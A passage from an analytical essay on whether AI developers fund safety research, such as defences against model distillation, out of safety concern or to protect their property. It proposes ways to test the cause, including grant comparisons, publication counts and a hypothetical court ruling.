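A company can still benefit from publishing research that embarrasses it, because doing so may attract staff who care about safety or persuade regulators that the company is honest. Companies may also have become less willing to share commercially useful results. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite a report that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. They think its move from pure research to developing the Gemini models probably also contributed to the fall.

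Developers appear willing to publish safety research, including unflattering results, but more reluctant when it would help a competitor build a better model. The record is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that they study safety only to protect their property.

### How to test for cause

One way to get better evidence would be to see whether researchers change topics when their incentives change, by comparing those who move from a university to a company with similar researchers who stay. If the ones who move switch from bias to distillation defences soon afterwards, the new employer may be the reason. But they may have moved because their interests had already changed.

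Grant competitions allow a fairer comparison, because applicants who narrowly win company funding are probably much like those who narrowly miss it. If the winners later choose different topics from the others, the money is a likely cause, unless the grant required them to work on what they had proposed.

Anthropic's disclosure of large distillation campaigns in February 2026 offers another test. As an invented example, suppose that company-funded groups published 10 papers on distillation defences in the year before and 40 in the year after, while independent groups went from 10 papers to 20. If both groups' output would otherwise have grown at the same rate, company funding would account for about 20 of the 30 additional papers from company-funded groups. A real study would have to allow for papers already under way when the news broke.

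Such a result would show that company funding mattered, but not whether the companies were worried about lost sales or dangerous copies. The scope of the defences in the papers could help distinguish between these concerns.

A change in the law could show the effect of the property motive more clearly. If a court ruled that distilling a competitor's model was theft of trade secrets, developers could rely more on lawsuits and would have less commercial need for technical defences, but a copied model without safeguards would be as dangerous as before. If companies then cut their research on distillation, that would be strong evidence that they had funded it mainly to protect their property, unless the ruling had also put most of the copiers out of business.

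The most direct evidence is inside the companies. Budgets and internal messages could show why a project received money, much as letters and court papers did in the disputes over copy protection. Developers could also publish how many safety papers they held back each year and whether the reason was security, competition, legal risk or poor quality, without revealing the papers' contents.
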